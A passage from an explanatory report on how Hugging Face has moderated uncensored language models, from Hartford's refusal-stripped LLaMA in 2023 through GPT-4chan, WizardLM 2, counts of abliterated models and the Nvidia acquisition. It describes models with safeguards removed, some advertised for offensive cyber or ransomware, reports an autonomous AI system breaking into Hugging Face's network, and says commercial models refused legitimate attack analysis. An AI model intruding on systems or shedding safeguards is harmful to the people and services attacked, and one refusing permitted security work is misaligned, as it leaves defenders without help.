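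It is unclear whether the change was related to the investigation. The proposal doesn't identify Ezi as a Hugging Face employee, and any user could suggest such an edit. Ezi may have been following up on the report for the company or helping as an ordinary user.

The new label was a small improvement because it no longer indicated that commercial use was allowed, though it still omitted Meta's terms. Another user warned Hartford that an Apache 2.0 licence might be irrevocable, so the first downloaders could perhaps keep using the model on those terms. That worry was probably misplaced, because Hartford could license only his own contribution, not any rights Meta might have had in the parameters.

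The warning that users are responsible for what they do with the model came later than the label. When Ezi proposed the change, the 7B model card in Cognitive Computations' repository was only 449 bytes long. The warning alone is about that long, and the card also had to include a description of the model, so Hartford must have added the warning on 11 May at the earliest. He made the same point at the end of his essay on 15 May, so he may have written both in the same week. There is no sign that Hugging Face asked him to add the warning.

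### The rules in May 2023

Meg had a written rule against personal attacks to enforce, but Hugging Face had published very little about which models it would accept. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) traces how the company's rules developed. Its August 2022 content policy separated "human" content, such as comments, from "technical" content, such as models and datasets. The policy had fairly clear guidelines for comments. For models, it offered a public discussion where people could give feedback, but there were no published principles for judging the result.

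Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) gave the company broad powers over what users uploaded. Anyone who posted a model guaranteed that they had the right to do so and that it did not infringe anyone else's rights, and agreed to cover the company's legal costs if their content led to a claim. The company could also remove content at any time, "at our sole discretion", if it had a concern, so it could have taken down Hartford's model without first proving that he had broken Meta's licence.

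Hugging Face was under little pressure to do so. Its terms gave an email address for DMCA complaints, but only for people whose own intellectual property was at stake. Meta could have used that address, but the complainant, who claimed no rights in LLaMA, could only file a public report. A report from an outsider has less legal force than a notice from the owner, though a host that knows about an infringement can't safely ignore it.

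### The rules since then

Hugging Face published *Announcing our new Community Policy* on 15 June 2023, about five weeks after the dispute. The company said it would not allow aggressive or harassing language towards users or staff, and that it wanted users and model owners to resolve conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

Hartford's case probably did not prompt the new policy, despite the timing. The announcement does not mention the dispute, and several teams had worked on the draft. The June policy also adopted three considerations that Hugging Face had already listed in its earlier newsletter: a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

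The new rules ended the separate treatment of models and, according to Gorwa and Veale, applied a single list of restricted content to everything on the site. The list included hate speech, content that promotes weapons development or self-harm, and content that violates "an applicable License". The complainant could have cited the licence rule had it existed in May. But Hartford's full weights stayed up under the new policy too, so either the company thought Meta's licence allowed them or it was not enforcing the rule without a request from Meta.

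Hugging Face sometimes enforced another party's terms. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that a Hugging Face co-founder had removed a model that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice. The co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software, and also cited Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent. 404 Media found that similar models of Joe Biden were still on the site, the sort of uneven enforcement Hartford's supporters had worried about.

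The current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors the terms of online platforms, had recorded no change to it by October 2026. Several parts go beyond anything in force in May 2023:

- Uploaders must try to minimise the risk that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material (the tracker's index ties this duty to Australian users).
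- An uploader can contest a copyright takedown, after which the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action.
- Users can complain about a moderation decision to the company's legal address or to an outside dispute body.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes Hugging Face's ban on content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas also notes that Hugging Face can moderate models case by case for risks that its list doesn't cover. Under these rules, the company can act against an uncensored model because of its intended purpose, its output or its assessed risks, but a lack of refusals is not a violation by itself.

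### GPT-4chan

A year before the complaint about Hartford, Hugging Face had disabled a language model for reasons unrelated to licences. In June 2022 the YouTuber and researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, an existing open model that he had trained further on posts from 4chan's politics board. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, puts the training data at 134.5 million posts, written over three and a half years. Kilcher then ran bots on the board without telling its users, and the bots posted more than 30,000 times within a few days.

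Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before he released GPT-4chan. The gating feature was not ready, and one employee later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait. He uploaded the model with an interactive demo that let visitors try it without downloading anything. One graduate student fed it ordinary tweets and got a racial slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

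Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on the model's page that the experiment on 4chan was "pretty bad and inappropriate". He was at first willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added clearer warnings and turned off the demo and one-click deployment. Staff rushed out the first version of gating, but soon afterwards disabled access completely.

By then, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, users had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, and several people had posted copies elsewhere. The notice that replaced the model referred to its "research scope" and classed as misuse any deliberate use of it to generate harmful content, such as hate speech or spam, on websites that prohibit bots. That is a reason to object to Kilcher's use of bots, but it doesn't explain why gating the model was not enough. Hugging Face had no content policy at the time,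 so the decision can't be compared with a published standard.

One anonymous user objected to the removal, arguing that "a model is a tool", much as Hartford would later compare his models to knives and cars. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher who had criticised the project, received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

The two models were nevertheless very different. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a host can judge a model by its maker's intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by uses that are likely or merely possible. Kilcher denied designing GPT-4chan to cause harm and called the project a prank, so his intentions were open to argument. But he had already used the model to flood a forum with posts and published a video about it. He had also chosen training data full of hate speech, which the model learned to imitate.

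Hartford had deleted refusals from his training data, not added hateful text, and nobody in the thread pointed to anyone his model had harmed. The only objection to its content would have been that people might misuse it, which was a reasonable concern given the harmful answers reporters later got from the 7B model. But a host that removed every model that could be misused would have to remove most capable open models, including LLaMA itself, which Meta had not trained to refuse requests either.

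### WizardLM 2

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a successor to the model whose training data Hartford had filtered. They withdrew it a few hours later. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* relays a report that they had accidentally missed the "toxicity testing" that Microsoft required before a release. Several people who had already downloaded the model put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

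WizardLM 2's makers, not Hugging Face, decided to withdraw it, whereas Hartford wanted his model online. The makers had skipped a test, and they did not announce that they had found anything dangerous in the model. WizardLM 2 also had its original training, so it was not an uncensored model in Hartford's sense.

404 Media concluded that nobody could effectively remove WizardLM 2 from the internet. That seems right, and it was also true of GPT-4chan once people had copied it. A takedown can still matter, because most people look for models on the main site and fewer will search elsewhere for a copy. Taking down Hartford's 7B model would have mattered less, because other users had posted conversions of it on the same site.

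### Uncensored models on the site since 2023

Hugging Face now hosts far more models like Hartford's than it did in 2023. For the 2025 study that counted 8,608 repositories, Sokhansanj wrote a program that searched names, tags and model cards on the site for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak". It then discarded duplicates and models for other tasks, such as generating images or recognising speech.

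The total is only a rough estimate of how many models have lost their safeguards. The search terms included "roleplay", which could bring in ordinary models for interactive fiction, and the program would miss an uncensored model whose maker used none of the terms. The total also counts copies and conversions separately. More than half of the models were in a file format designed for home computers.

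Sokhansanj also tested a selection of the models on unsafe requests about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. The unmodified models complied with 18.8 per cent of the requests and the modified ones with an average of 74.1 per cent. These tests are much better evidence than the handful of prompts that reporters tried in 2023, although a selection can't establish the rate for all 8,608 models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion, so a person doesn't need an especially large model to get these answers.

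The top 5 per cent of accounts supplied the models behind over 60 per cent of downloads. A host that wanted to restrict uncensored models could therefore affect most downloads by dealing with a small number of accounts, at least until people moved to other suppliers. The download figures need some caution, because Hugging Face counts someone who fetches the same model on three machines three times.

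Later counts used narrower definitions. In May 2026, NPR reported more than 6,000 models, counting only abliterated ones. In July, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Sokhansanj searched for more words and in more places, so neither figure means that the number has fallen since 2025. Hugging Face had more than 3 million models in September 2026, so 6,500 would be about 0.2 per cent of them.

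Hugging Face does remove some disputed models. In early October 2026 it took down a modified version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, with gated access, along with other unrestricted models. A different developer's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, was also still up. Its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

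Staff may have judged models by the purpose their makers advertised. The policy bans content designed for attacks, and a model's name can be evidence of its design. But makers could easily get around such a rule by choosing a blander name, and it doesn't explain why the ransomware model stayed up. Perhaps staff only act on models that come to their attention. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but offering ready-made models to everyone was still a problem.

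In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, writes that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but that this "did not work." The analysis involved sending the models large amounts of real attack material, which their safeguards presumably blocked. Boudier advises security teams to have an open model ready on their own machines. The incident supports Hartford's claim that refusals can block legitimate work.

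On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The change of ownership may affect the site's approach more than any recent edit to its rules. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would remain open to models "from every model builder". Two months later, Stokel-Walker still found thousands of models without safeguards on the site.
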